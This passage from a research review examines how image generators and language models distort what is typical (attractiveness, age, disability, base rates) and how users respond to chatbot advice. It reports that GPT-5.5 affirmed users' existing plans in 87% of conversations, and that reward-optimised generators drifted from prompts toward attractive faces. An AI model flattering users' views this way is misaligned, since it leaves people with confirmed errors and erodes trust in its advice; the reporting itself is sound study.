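Midjourney's gap more than halved as measured by the programs but grew by two-thirds in the human ratings. OpenAI's gap fell on both measures, but its small drop in the human ratings could be due to chance, because people rated only 29 to 37 images from each version.

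The human ratings are the better guide to what people find attractive. The programs' scores correlated with them at only 0.48 to 0.61, and the program the researchers chose as their main measure narrowly missed the standard they had set for it in advance. Alvero and colleagues suggest that programs trained on real photographs may miss whatever makes newer synthetic faces appealing, but they didn't test this. If so, a developer who relied on such programs could conclude that the problem was nearly solved even though people would notice little change.

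### Who gets the most attractive faces

Scores also differed by racial group. Averaged over all generators and programs, faces from prompts containing "White" scored highest and those from prompts containing "Nigerian" scored lowest. Both main programs scored every generator's White faces above its Black and Nigerian ones. The top of the ranking differed between programs, with MEBeauty placing Korean faces first, but all three programs placed Ethiopian, Black and Nigerian faces in the bottom three.

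A scoring program biased toward White faces would produce the same ranking, so the researchers checked how the programs scored real photographs. White faces outscored Black ones there too, but by much less. On one main program the gap was 0.23 points for real photographs and 0.61 for generated faces, and on the other it was 0.38 and 0.74. Differences in age, skin lightness, hair, makeup and dozens of other measured features explained less than a quarter of the gap between White and Black generated faces on either program. These checks can't rule out that the programs raise a White face's score more than a Black face's for the same improvement.

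Selective publication might contribute if published pictures of White people more often show actors and models, while those of Nigerians more often come from news reports. Nobody has counted such pictures and compared them with the generators' output.

### Judging quality and rewarding beauty

Preference training could make an image generator's faces too attractive even if it had learned from ordinary photographs. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, traced this effect from human raters to generated pictures.

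The researchers asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and told them that AI had generated every face, though two in each set were real photographs of celebrities. Some participants ranked the faces by image quality and others by their own aesthetic preference. They then rated each face's attractiveness. The researchers compared only the two real photographs in each set, since neither could contain flaws from an image generator.

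Participants tended to give a higher rank to the photograph they found more attractive, even when asked about quality. This tendency was stronger with the aesthetic instruction. However, they rated attractiveness after ranking the photographs, so ranking a face highly may have led some people to rate it as more attractive.

In preference training, a reward model predicts raters' choices. To see which features these models score highly, Mannering and colleagues used software to alter 100 celebrity faces, strengthening or weakening one of 40 features at a time, such as blond hair, a double chin or general attractiveness. They then measured how closely each feature tracked the score. For comparison, they included two scoring models not trained on people's choices between generated images.

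| Scoring model | Learned from such choices | Feature with the strongest correlation | Correlation with "attractive" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | Attractive | 0.68 |
| PickScore | Yes | Attractive | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | Yes | Attractive | 0.52 |
| MPS | Yes | Attractive | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | Yes | Narrow eyes (−0.39) | 0.30 |
| LAION-Aesthetics | No | Blond hair (0.37) | Not in the top five |
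| CLIP | No | Heavy makeup (−0.33) | Not in the top five |

Attractiveness had the strongest influence on the scores of four of the five reward models. Three of them also gave clearly lower scores to chubby faces (correlations of −0.45 to −0.58), and two gave higher scores to young ones. ImageReward had the weakest preference for attractive faces, and the instructions to its raters put the least weight on personal taste.

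Editing one feature of a picture can change other features or the picture's quality, so the researchers repeated the test on unedited photographs, using HPSv3, the only one of these reward models whose training included real images. Its scores correlated with attractiveness at 0.35 in each of two collections, which is a much weaker link but one that editing flaws can't have caused.

Mannering and colleagues then trained image generators to score higher on the reward models, using HPSv2.1 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and PickScore for a small generator of celebrity faces. In both cases the faces became more attractive, younger and more often female.

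Another test used the reward model HPSv2.1 to steer image generators given the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". The attractiveness of the faces from one generator, PixArt-α, rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward model gave these faces higher scores even though they no longer matched the prompt. The program that measured attractiveness in these tests agreed with human labels only 81% of the time, but measurement error is unlikely to explain such a large change.

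Competition between developers may also push generators toward attractive faces. Public leaderboards rank generators by asking people to choose between two images. Using their participants' rankings, the researchers simulated a contest between attractive generated faces and less attractive real ones. The generated faces finished about 124 rating points ahead, which corresponds to winning roughly two-thirds of comparisons. When the real faces were the more attractive ones, they led by only 12 points, though the difference in attractiveness was also much smaller. The simulation shows that a leaderboard could reward attractiveness, but it doesn't measure how much any existing leaderboard does.

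### What the training pictures contribute

Generators seem to draw unusually attractive people even without preference training. Stable Diffusion 1.5 came out in 2022, before any of the five reward models, and the programs in Alvero and colleagues' study rated its faces about 1.25 standard deviations more attractive than the photographs. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large had no preference training either, according to Mannering and colleagues' review of developers' documents. Human raters scored its faces 1.19 points above the photographs, compared with 1.38 for Qwen-Image, which did have preference training, though the two generators differ in many other ways.

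The gap could instead come from the training pictures. People post the best of several photographs, advertisers hire models, and celebrities appear in far more pictures than other people. But nobody has measured how attractive the faces in these generators' training data are, so the evidence that selective publication caused the gap is indirect.

The finished faces alone can't show how much of their attractiveness comes from the choice of which photographs to publish and how much comes from raters' preferences. Suppose attractiveness follows a bell curve and selection raised its average by 1.23 standard deviations. Each extra standard deviation would then have to make a face *e*^1.23, or about 3.4, times as likely to appear. Either cause could produce that whole factor by itself, or the photographs could contribute a factor of 2 and the raters 1.7.

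An older generator, StyleGAN2, gives a partial check because its training photographs are public and it had no preference training. Its faces scored 0.45 and 0.39 standard deviations above those photographs on the two main programs, so a generator can itself make faces more attractive than the ones it was trained on. This is possibly because people tend to find blended, average-looking faces attractive, and a generator that stays close to the middle of its training data will produce such faces without any bias toward beauty. The check used only 211 StyleGAN2 faces.

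In Alvero and colleagues' study, generated faces varied more in attractiveness than the photographs did, with a variance 1.5 to 2.8 times as large on the two main programs. If staying close to the average explained the whole gap, one would expect them to vary little. But these figures combine 27 generators, and some of the variation comes from differences between them.

### Women younger than their colleagues

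Age is easier to check than attractiveness because it has a true value. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) compared online pictures, language models and the US census. The census shows no systematic age difference between men and women in the workforce, but women look younger than men in pictures from Google, Wikipedia and other sites. Among film and television celebrities with known birth dates, the women were on average 6.5 years younger than the men in the pictures.

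Celebrities don't represent other workers, so the researchers also matched Google's pictures of 867 occupations to census categories. In sales, for instance, women were older than men in every census year examined, but in the pictures the men were older.

Language models had learned a similar association. In GPT-2, the more strongly a role such as "intern" or "chairman" was associated with men, the more strongly it was associated with older age (a correlation of 0.87). The researchers also had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 résumés for people with male and female names in 54 occupations. It made the women 1.6 years younger than men in the same occupation and gave them 0.9 years less experience.

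This comes close to a full comparison of what people publish, what a model produces and what the population is like, and all the errors are in the same direction. The evidence about text is the weakest part. GPT-4o mini's training data isn't public, and the researchers inferred what online writing is like from word associations in other language models, without counting the ages that writers give. The error in the résumés is also much smaller than the gap among celebrities.

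Image models can get men's ages wrong too. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) tested GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image with prompts that didn't specify what the person should look like. It found that GPT's people looked 31.7 years old on average, and Gemini's looked more than five years younger. The average American adult is in their late forties. A program estimated the ages of the people in the images and may have mistaken smooth skin for youth, but the people that language models invented for Amidei and colleagues were about as young, and the models generated those ages directly.

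Newer versions don't necessarily correct this. Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, found that people looked younger in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium than in version 2.1. They also compared faces from plain prompts with those each version generated from prompts for attractive and unattractive people. Women's faces from plain prompts were closer to the unattractive ones in the older version but closer to the attractive ones in the newer version. Men's faces showed no such reversal on the main measure.

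That result may exaggerate the change, because each version was measured against its own attractive and unattractive faces. If the newer version caricatures "unattractive" people more, its plain faces will seem closer to the attractive ones even if the plain faces haven't changed. The programs used in Alvero and colleagues' study detected little difference between the same two versions.

### When a language model writes the description

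*Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model makes the people in generated images more idealised. The researchers wrote 1,496 short prompts, such as "a man with deep wrinkles", using positive, negative and neutral adjectives that GPT-4 had suggested. Two image generators made pictures from these prompts and from longer descriptions that small Llama and DeepSeek models had written based on the same prompts.

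Sixty women and non-binary people in Britain, all regular users of social media, rated 1,200 of the pictures. They judged 74% of the people pictured to be between 18 and 34, an age group that includes fewer than a third of British adults. They put 86.5% in the three lightest of six skin types. The skin-type figure is harder to interpret, because the study doesn't compare it with a population and more than four-fifths of people in Britain are White.

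The pictures based on language models' descriptions didn't differ significantly from the others on any of the eight questions, including those on age, skin tone and whether the picture seemed to have a beauty filter, so the language models didn't make the people noticeably more idealised. The models may still have described idealised people, because the generators could have drawn young, light-skinned people whatever the description said. For example, when given "a woman with narrow lips", the generators produced women with fuller ones. The researchers had the pictures rated but not the descriptions, so the result is weak evidence of how language models imagine an ordinary body.

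Prompts with negative traits, such as frizzy hair or a wide nose, produced more sexualised pictures. This result doesn't fit a simple drift toward a respectable ideal. It could reflect the kinds of websites where such words appear next to pictures of people, though Dinkar and colleagues didn't examine the training data.

Dinkar and colleagues also point to "negative prompts", lists of things a generator should avoid, which some developers recommend adding to a request. "Ugly" is a common entry, alongside extra limbs and badly drawn hands. A user who adds such a list will get more attractive people, whatever the generator learned from photographs or raters. Their own study used no negative prompts, so these lists can't explain its results.

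### Bodies in writing

Disability is one of the few aspects of ordinary bodies that researchers have tested in language models' writing. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher, 2026) compared social media posts that models wrote as disabled people with posts by real disabled people. The models' posts were over-idealised and left out many of the difficulties the real writers described.

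If the models had copied what disabled people post, they would have described more hardship, so over-reporting of hardship can't explain the error. Bombieri and colleagues describe the error as overcompensation, in which a model avoids negative stereotypes by making a group's life look better than it is. Preference training could encourage this if raters dislike gloomy portrayals of disabled people. The models could also have imitated charity campaigns and magazine profiles. The study compares the models' posts with disabled people's posts, so it doesn't show how closely either set matches the lives of most disabled people, many of whom never post about their disability.

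The nearest evidence on weight comes from Anderson and colleagues' invented residents of Colorado and Mississippi. Body mass index differed clearly between the two states in the models' answers, but a model could reproduce that difference and still make people in both states too thin. Reweighting the invented people to match the census made GPT-4.1's distribution of body mass index less accurate in both states. The model may have assigned body weights to the wrong age or income groups, so that correcting each group's share of the population made the overall distribution worse.

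There seems to be no published test of whether language models describe people of ordinary weight and height when the prompt specifies neither. National health surveys weigh and measure thousands of people, so a researcher could easily compare their figures with the weights of people a model invents. About 40% of American adults are obese, so if few of the invented people were obese, the model would be leaving out a large part of the population.

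### Real candidates after invented ones

Attractive invented faces can also affect how people judge real ones. In a separate experiment, Alvero and colleagues asked 570 American adults to assess applicants for a customer service job. Participants first rated the same four candidates, which gave the researchers a measure of how strict each person was. They then rated 20 more. Twelve of these were real people who were identical for everyone, and the other eight, mixed in among them, depended on the group to which the researchers had randomly assigned the participant:

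| Group | The eight faces that differed | Average attractiveness (out of 7) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real | Unedited photographs | 2.99 |
| Retouched | The same photographs with smoother, brighter skin | Not rated by people |
| AI-generated | Faces that earlier raters had found very attractive | 5.75 |

The written qualifications in each position were the same for all groups, and profiles had no names. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how hireable and how trustworthy each candidate seemed, and decided whether to offer an interview.

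Participants who had seen the AI-generated faces judged the twelve identical candidates more harshly:

| Judgement of the twelve identical candidates | Real group | Retouched group | AI-generated group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hireability | 5.26 | 5.26 | 5.07 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.22 | 5.23 | 5.00 |
| Offered an interview | 77.4% | 78.2% | 72.5% |

After adjusting for how strict participants were, the researchers estimated that hireability fell by 0.15 points and trustworthiness by 0.17. Interview offers fell by about five per 100 candidates. All three drops were statistically significant, though those in hireability and interviews only just passed the usual threshold.

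Candidates with AI-generated faces scored slightly higher than those with real faces, by 0.16 points on hireability and 0.13 on trustworthiness. Their higher interview rate (84.8% against 82.5%) could be due to chance. The higher ratings make it less likely that participants had become suspicious of everyone after noticing fake pictures.

Retouching had no detectable effect on any judgement, but it was a much weaker treatment than showing AI-generated faces. The researchers imitated a popular photo app's one-tap enhancement, which raised a face's attractiveness by only about 0.13 points when a program scored it on a five-point scale. Human raters scored the AI-generated faces nearly three points higher than the real ones on a seven-point scale. The experiment didn't include real photographs as attractive as the AI-generated faces, which might have had the same effect.

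The two sets of faces differed in polish and racial mix, so attractiveness may not be the only cause. Contrast with the previous face doesn't explain the result well, because the effect wasn't stronger immediately after an AI-generated face and didn't grow as participants saw more of them. The eight faces were also more attractive than the highest average for any generator, 5.16, so ordinary generated pictures would probably have a smaller effect. The experiment covered only one job and one sitting.

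## What is known about effects on users

In the hiring experiment, AI-generated faces led people to judge real candidates slightly more harshly. No published experiment appears to have similarly tested chatbots' picture of ordinary life by changing the base rates a chatbot gives and measuring what users then believe, decide or feel. The evidence on harm comes from studies of separate steps that could lead to it, and most of these studies have little to do with what is typical.

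### Four steps to a harm

A user is harmed only if the model is wrong about what is typical, the error reaches the answer, the user believes it, and the user makes a worse decision or feels worse as a result.

Suppose a woman with a low income scores 10 on the PHQ-8 depression questionnaire and asks a chatbot whether that is normal for someone in her situation. In Keough's study, the low-income people invented by models averaged 9.7. Real low-income adults averaged 4.3, or about 5.5 if they were also on Medicaid. A chatbot that overestimated depression in the same way would tell her that her score was about average. If she believed it, she might not see a doctor, although doctors usually consider treatment at a score of 10.

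Each of these steps could go differently. The model might invent gloomy patients but recall the survey's figures when asked. It might leave out the comparison and tell her that a score of 10 is a reason to see a doctor, which is good advice whatever the average is. She might doubt the answer because few people she knows seem to feel as she does, or believe it and make an appointment anyway. If each step had an even chance of following from the one before, one such conversation in 16 would end in harm. That could still harm many people, because so many ask chatbots about their health or pay.

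The error in this example would make the woman feel better but lead her to make a worse decision. An inflated salary estimate could make a fairly paid nurse unhappy, but it could also prompt an underpaid one to ask for a raise. A study that measured only users' mood would miss the harm to the woman and count the underpaid nurse's disappointment as a harm.

### From the model to its advice

A model that makes an error when researchers question it may not make the same error when it talks to a user. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with GPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 to make the choice itself, it gave the charity the full £97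 every time. But the amounts it suggested to participants averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' average of £35.90.

The researchers think the model adjusted to what each person already wanted. It affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, while human advisers did so in 47%. A chatbot that behaves like this may confirm a user's mistaken idea of what is normal rather than introduce a mistaken idea.

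Participants found GPT-5.5 much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but the conversations had no detectable effect on donations. Donations averaged £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. Each average has a margin of error of about £4, so Maier and colleagues can't rule out a modest effect. Advice that mostly endorses a plan also gives people little reason to change it.

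Language models sometimes include unusual figures in their advice. In Cohen and colleagues' study of freelancers, models recommended high hourly rates, but the study didn't test whether any freelancer would adopt them.

### Why users may not notice an error

People are poor at detecting an unreliable chatbot unless someone tells them when it is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, each with two possible answers. Participants then discussed five of them with a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer, and could change their minds after each conversation.

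When participants learned the correct answer each time, they came to trust a consistently right model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the consistently wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the consistently right one 38%, though the researchers treat the two as equally persuasive. True claims were more convincing than false ones only when participants had been very confident in their original answer.

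People rarely find out when a chatbot is wrong about ordinary life, for example when it overstates a typical nurse's pay or understates how many couples argue about money. Most people also have no confident estimate of such things, so they may believe a false figure almost as readily as a true one.

However, these puzzles were hard, and students in a preliminary test got only 47% right, about the same as guessing. The model also tried to persuade participants for up to five minutes, while a chatbot may give a wrong base rate in a single sentence. Jones and colleagues found that conversations were much more persuasive than one-line hints. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), 377 people judged whether the person in a photograph was over 21 and then saw an AI system's recommendation, without any conversation. They kept their answer 78.6% of the time, although in some of those cases the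 recommendation presumably matched it.

A model may influence people even if they think poorly of it. *DeliberationBench* (2026) measured how conversations with several models changed people's views on 65 policy questions. Participants rated GPT-5 below the other models on most qualities, such as how accurate and compelling it seemed, but it changed their views about as much as the others.

### Advice that people rate highly

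Users may have good reason to trust a chatbot if its advice is better than what they can get elsewhere. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 50 posts from r/getdisciplined, a Reddit forum about self-discipline. For each post they collected the top-voted comment, another highly rated comment, and replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The 161 raters, whom the paper calls experts, were online survey workers with jobs such as teaching, counselling, personal training and human resources. They didn't know which replies came from a model.

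The raters preferred replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 over the Reddit comments, including for effectiveness, clarity and support. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than the newer GPT-5 on most qualities, but the difference wasn't significant when the raters ranked the replies.

Another 49 raters then compared edited replies to 25 of the posts. Top Reddit comments that a model had revised on its own did best overall. The model had lengthened them from an average of 113 words to 317. Reddit comments that a model had revised using the first raters' suggestions stayed at about 120 words and did worst. Length, or the detail that comes with it, may therefore have influenced the ratings considerably.

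Nobody in these studies followed the advice, and Kumar and colleagues didn't ask raters to check claims about how common anything is. A reply to someone who struggles to get out of bed could therefore score well even if it claimed that most successful people exercise before 6 a.m.

Some users are careful with the advice they get. Tseng and Liang (2026), in *Chat, Should I Leave Him?*, collected 90 prompts from 25 people who use AI for advice on sex, dating and relationships, and interviewed 17 users. They describe users' tactics for getting around a chatbot's weaknesses, including its tendency to agree with them. In another small interview study, *From Content to Strategy* (2026), about half of the participants said AI helped them manage their relationships. These people tended to use it less over time, partly because they felt they had learned to communicate on their own. Both studies are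 too small to show how common such habits are.

### Following advice without feeling better

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran a randomised trial to see what people do after a chatbot advises them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 2,302 people in Britain. Most participants spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies.

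In one trial, 75.6% of people who had discussed a personal problem with a language model said two to three weeks later that they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of a control group who had received suggestions about their hobbies. Among people with the most serious problems, 62% still said they had followed the advice. People were also somewhat more likely to follow advice that surprised them, though the trial found only a correlation. If the same is true of claims about other people, which the trial didn't test, a wrong figure might influence users partly because it is unexpected.

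Immediately after the conversation, the advice group had slightly lower wellbeing than the control group, by 0.09 on a score combining several questionnaires. By the follow-up the difference was 0.02, which could be due to chance. About 6% to 8% of people got noticeably worse on short screening tests for depression or anxiety, whether or not they had discussed a personal problem.

These results count against the idea that one session of ordinary advice does lasting damage to the average user. But the trial relied on participants' reports of their own behaviour, and because both groups talked to a chatbot, it can't show how people would have felt without one. The researchers also used a filter to replace harmful replies, though only 0.09% of the model's messages seemed to need it. More importantly for base rates, Luettgau and colleagues didn't test whether what GPT-4o told people about others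 was true. An average near zero could include some people who felt worse after an inflated comparison and others who felt better after an accurate one.

Repeated use may make people more receptive to a language model's advice. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model every day for five days. One version of the model used summaries of earlier conversations, another used answers from a long questionnaire, and a third had no information about the person. Willingness to take the advice increased over the five days with all three, though only by about a third of a point on the study's rating scale with the third version. Willingness started lower with the personalised versions. Otherwise, personalisation mostly made little difference, and it didn't make people accept more of the model's impossible suggestions in a separate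 task.

By the end of Akbulut and colleagues' five-day study about relationships, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. For two of the three versions, they had also become less comfortable asking people. In Pachur's analysis, the deaths people could recall among those they knew predicted their estimates of how people die, so someone who stops talking to friends about marriage or money may lose a useful check on what a chatbot tells them. But Akbulut and colleagues had everyone use a chatbot, so they can't rule out that taking part in any five-day study about relationships would have had the same effect.

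Chatbots can also affect wellbeing in ways that don't depend on users' beliefs about what is normal. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use of companion chatbots to lower wellbeing through less contact with people. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that people felt happier after short conversations with a chatbot than after writing about the same topics in a journal. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week experiment with 981 people, had loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use as its main outcomes, but not beliefs about what is normal. Such a study couldn't attribute a change in wellbeing to a mistaken picture of other people's lives.

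### What happens when people misjudge their peers

The best reason to expect harm comes from research on people's mistaken beliefs about each other. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) summarises surveys of Princeton undergraduates that Prentice and Miller published in 1993. Students were less comfortable with campus drinking than they thought the average student was. This misperception was correlated with feeling more alienated and being less willing to act on their own views, though students who already felt alienated may have been worse at judging their peers. According to *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), later studies found similar misperceptions about climate policy and gender norms.

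A chatbot could create or reinforce such a belief, for instance by repeating the low estimates of young people's loneliness that models gave in Li, Rettinger and Beyer's study. No study appears to have tested whether hearing such an estimate makes people lonelier.

Experiments on student drinking provide causal evidence that beliefs about other people can matter. Most students in many countries overestimate how much their peers drink, according to *Cognitive-Affective Change Mechanisms in Personalized Normative Feedback*. In the treatment, a computer shows students three figures: how much they drink, how much they think others drink, and how much others actually drink. It often adds a ranking, such as "you drink as much or more than 72%" of students on campus.

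*Stand-Alone Personalized Normative Feedback for College Student Drinkers* (Dotson, Dunn and Bowers, 2015) combined eight studies with 2,050 participants. Students who received the feedback reduced their drinking by about 0.29 standard deviations more than the control groups did. If the changes follow a bell curve, the average student with feedback cut down by more than about 61% of the control students did. The effect on alcohol-related problems, such as injuries and missed classes, was about half as large.

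Students who received feedback reported having about three fewer drinks a week, but this seems to be a comparison with their own earlier drinking, so some of the drop might have happened without the feedback. The first follow-ups came only 4 to 20 weeks later. All the figures are self-reported, and students who have just learned that they drink more than their peers have a reason to report drinking less.

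Attempts to correct beliefs haven't always worked. Dotson and colleagues cite a review in which large poster-style campaigns about normal drinking had little or no effect on students' beliefs, drinking or alcohol-related problems. One proposed explanation is that the campaigns were impersonal. A chatbot's answer about a user's own drinking is more like individual feedback, so it might have more influence than a poster.

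All this evidence concerns true corrections. A false figure might work the same way, so a chatbot that overstated how much students drink might encourage a student to drink more. If models instead lean toward healthy amounts, as Sivaprasad and colleagues propose, they would understate normal drinking and might lead some users to cut down.

### When a chatbot's picture is better than the user's

Someone whose idea of a normal salary comes from social media may be further from the truth than a chatbot is. GPT-5.4 nearly always gave accurate average wages when OpenAI told it to use an official source. A user who believed that most people their age earned six figures would learn otherwise from such an answer, and might feel better.

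Several experiments suggest that people accept corrections from chatbots. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic policy on which they disagreed with most academic economists. Afterwards, their views were an average of 1.20 points closer to the economists' on a scale from 0 to 4. Participants who had read that the model was politically biased were harder to persuade. The 1.20 points probably overstate the effect of the conversation, because the researchers chose people based on their answers to a question, and some people who give extreme answers give milder ones when asked again. Every group talked to the model, so the study could not measure how much views would have shifted without a conversation.

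In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), participants rated whether statements were true. The ratings of those who received personalised replies from a model moved 0.35 points toward the right answer, compared with 0.1 points for the control group.

Showing people survey data can change their estimates. In *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance* (2025), participants who saw real data lowered their exaggerated estimates of the other party's views by 13 points on one set of questions and 38 on another. In the test, they had to recall figures they had seen earlier, so the results may reflect memory more than belief.

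A chatbot can also give useful advice while having a poor idea of what is typical. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study that simulated people following AI models' financial advice throughout their lives. Most of the simulated users over 30 built meaningful savings, and many retired with more than $1 million. Around 40% of the real people who wrote the prompts had less than $10,000. The advice to save could be sound for them, but a model that presented the simulated users' savings as normal would be wrong and discouraging.

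Even a wrong figure can improve a user's estimate. Suppose students at a college have six drinks a week on average, but one student thinks the average is ten. A chatbot biased toward healthy amounts tells the student it is three. If the student moves halfway toward that answer, the new estimate is 6.5, much closer to the truth. A student who started with the correct figure of six and also moved halfway would end up with a less accurate estimate of 4.5.

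An experiment on base rates would need to record what participants believed at the start. Researchers could then give one group a model's estimate, another the survey figure, and a third a selection of popular social media posts on the same subject. They could ask everyone for a new estimate and a rating of their own life immediately afterwards and again a few weeks later. At the follow-up, they could also ask what participants had done about their pay, drinking or health. For ethical reasons, they would have to give everyone the correct figures at the end.

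## Attempts to correct the picture

The most direct way to correct a model's idea of what is normal is to give it the right figure. Google tried this in 2024 with DataGemma, a set of language models connected to Data Commons, the company's free collection of statistics from census bureaus, health agencies and the United Nations.

### Looking the figure up

Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing When to Ask*, describe two ways of connecting a language model to a database of official statistics. In the first, the model writes its answer as usual but adds a short question beside each statistic, which the researchers trained it to do with about 400 examples. Software turns each question into a database query and shows the official figure next to the model's own. In the second, a model breaks the user's question into simpler ones, software fetches the matching tables, and a larger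 model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reads the tables and writes the answer.

The researchers wrote 101 test questions. With the side-by-side method, the smaller model's own figures were right 5% of the time and the larger model's 17%, while the figures from Data Commons were right about 58%. Many of the wrong Data Commons figures were related statistics, often returned because the database didn't have the right one. When Gemini read the tables first, about 99% of the numbers it cited matched them. Without the tables it gave far fewer numbers, and only 39% of those were accurate. It was less reliable at interpreting the tables. Between 6% and 20% of its conclusions were wrong, and others went beyond the data. For example, it took a median age of 35 as a sign of many young professionals and families.

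The main weakness was coverage. Even with the tables, Gemini gave statistics from Data Commons for only 24% to 29% of the test questions. Data Commons often had no relevant data, and it has much less on other countries than on the United States.

Google has since made the data easier to reach. Shah (2025), in *Introducing the Data Commons Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*, announced a connection based on a common standard that lets AI programs request data from outside services. Moscoe (2026), in *Access public data insights faster*, announced a free, Google-hosted version. A US government pilot suggests that such connections can make answers much more accurate. According to FedScoop, ChatGPT and Gemini at first correctly answered 2.1% of questions about a federal collection of local health data and none about federal spending. With a direct connection to the data, accuracy rose to 95%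 on both.

A model can also retrieve an outdated figure. The OECD's *Protecting data quality in the AI era of official statistics* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT assessed 217 retracted research articles, 30 times each, and never mentioned a retraction. The OECD warns that statistics an agency has replaced or discontinued could keep circulating in the same way.

### Why web search left 11 scores at zero

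In the survey benchmark, Plečko and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 web search for 11 tasks on which it had scored zero, and it scored zero on all of them again. This is surprising given the results above, and they don't explain it.

All 11 tasks ask about combinations of characteristics, such as marijuana use by education and race, or health insurance by education and sex. Plečko and colleagues estimated the real rates for these groups by fitting a statistical model to individual survey records, so the exact figures are unlikely to be on any web page. A search might find the rate for women and the rate for graduates, but these don't determine the rate for female graduates. For example, if 50% of women, men, graduates and non-graduates alike have tried marijuana, and the four combined groups are the same size, the rate could be 50% in every combined group, or 40% for female graduates and male non-graduates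 and 60% for the other two.

GPT-4.1 may have needed to calculate the answer rather than search for it. *Trusting your LLM* (Dotter and Shao, 2026) found that models were much more accurate on complex statistical data when they could run code on it, and made large errors when they could only reason. GPT-4.1 could have found the survey's website and still been unable to work out the answer.

The scoring could also hide an improvement, because scores can't fall below zero. If the uninformed guess was off by 4 points on average, and web search cut the model's average error from 20 points to 5, the model would score zero with or without search. The result therefore doesn't show that search is useless for base rates. Plečko and colleagues also tried search only on tasks where the model had already failed.

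### Training on survey data

Survey data can also be used to train models. Plečko and colleagues had a model write 2,500 short stories about real respondents to a drug survey and 2,500 about real respondents to a health survey. One story describes Ethan, a 22-year-old who works part-time in a bookshop and has never tried marijuana, cocaine or heroin. People have little reason to write about someone like Ethan, so the stories supply some of what selective writing leaves out, in roughly the right proportions.

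The researchers trained small versions of Llama 3 and Mistral on these stories, then asked them for probabilities from the drug survey. Llama improved on six of the ten tasks that involved one characteristic, and Mistral improved on three. Neither improved on any of the 33 tasks that involved several. Results on the health survey were mixed, and Mistral got worse on some tasks.

The 2,500 stories may have been too few. Six age bands, four levels of education and five racial groups make 120 combinations, or about 21 stories each if they are equally common. If half of a group had tried marijuana, the rate in a random sample of 21 would typically be off by about 11 percentage points. A model can also learn from similar groups, but the stories still give it little information about any one combination. Plečko and colleagues chose not to train on the summary statistics because they wanted to know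 whether a model could learn the rates from descriptions of individuals.

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, did train on the summary statistics. They used 3,229 opinion questions from the Pew Research Center, with the share of each of 22 groups that gave each answer. The training reduces this penalty:

penalty = sum over answers of (real share) × log(real share / model's probability)

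If a group splits 70% to 30% on a question, a model that gives these probabilities has a penalty of zero. A model that gives 90% and 10% has a penalty of about 0.15, and one that gives the majority answer 100% has an infinite penalty. The model therefore has to learn the spread of answers as well as the most common one.

Suh and colleagues tested four models on questions that weren't in the training data. The distance between the largest Llama 3 model's answers and people's fell from 0.138 to 0.094. Spreading the probability evenly over the answers gave a distance of 0.178, and two samples of the same people differed by 0.031. Across the models and two test sets, the published distances were 32% to 42% lower than the best alternative's, although the abstract gives a maximum of 46%. The models improved about as much on age groups, which were not among the 22 groups in the training data, as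 on the groups that were. A version of Llama 2 also began to reproduce which levels of education give similar answers.

These gains are large, but they concern only opinions. The study didn't test whether the same training would improve estimates of income or illness, or estimates for groups that combine several characteristics. Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much data would only lower Mistral's distance from 0.096 to 0.07.

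The training target seems to matter a great deal. da Silva and colleagues trained six models on typical German or Mexican answers to the World Values Survey, a method called cultural fine-tuning. Training on the Mexican answers raised the match between the models' average answers and the Mexican average by 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the overall score within Mexico, which also depends on the differences between groups, fell by 0.010. The median score for how much the groups differed fell from 0.62 to 0.42. This makes sense if the training gives one answer for a whole country, because a model can then do well by giving the same answer for young and old Mexicans.

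Da Silva and colleagues also tried training a model on subgroup answers, as Suh and colleagues had, but it still did badly at reproducing which groups resemble each other. They used only one small model for this, so the finding only weakly contradicts Suh and colleagues' result. It suggests, though, that the gains may depend on the model and the questions.

### Asking for the whole distribution

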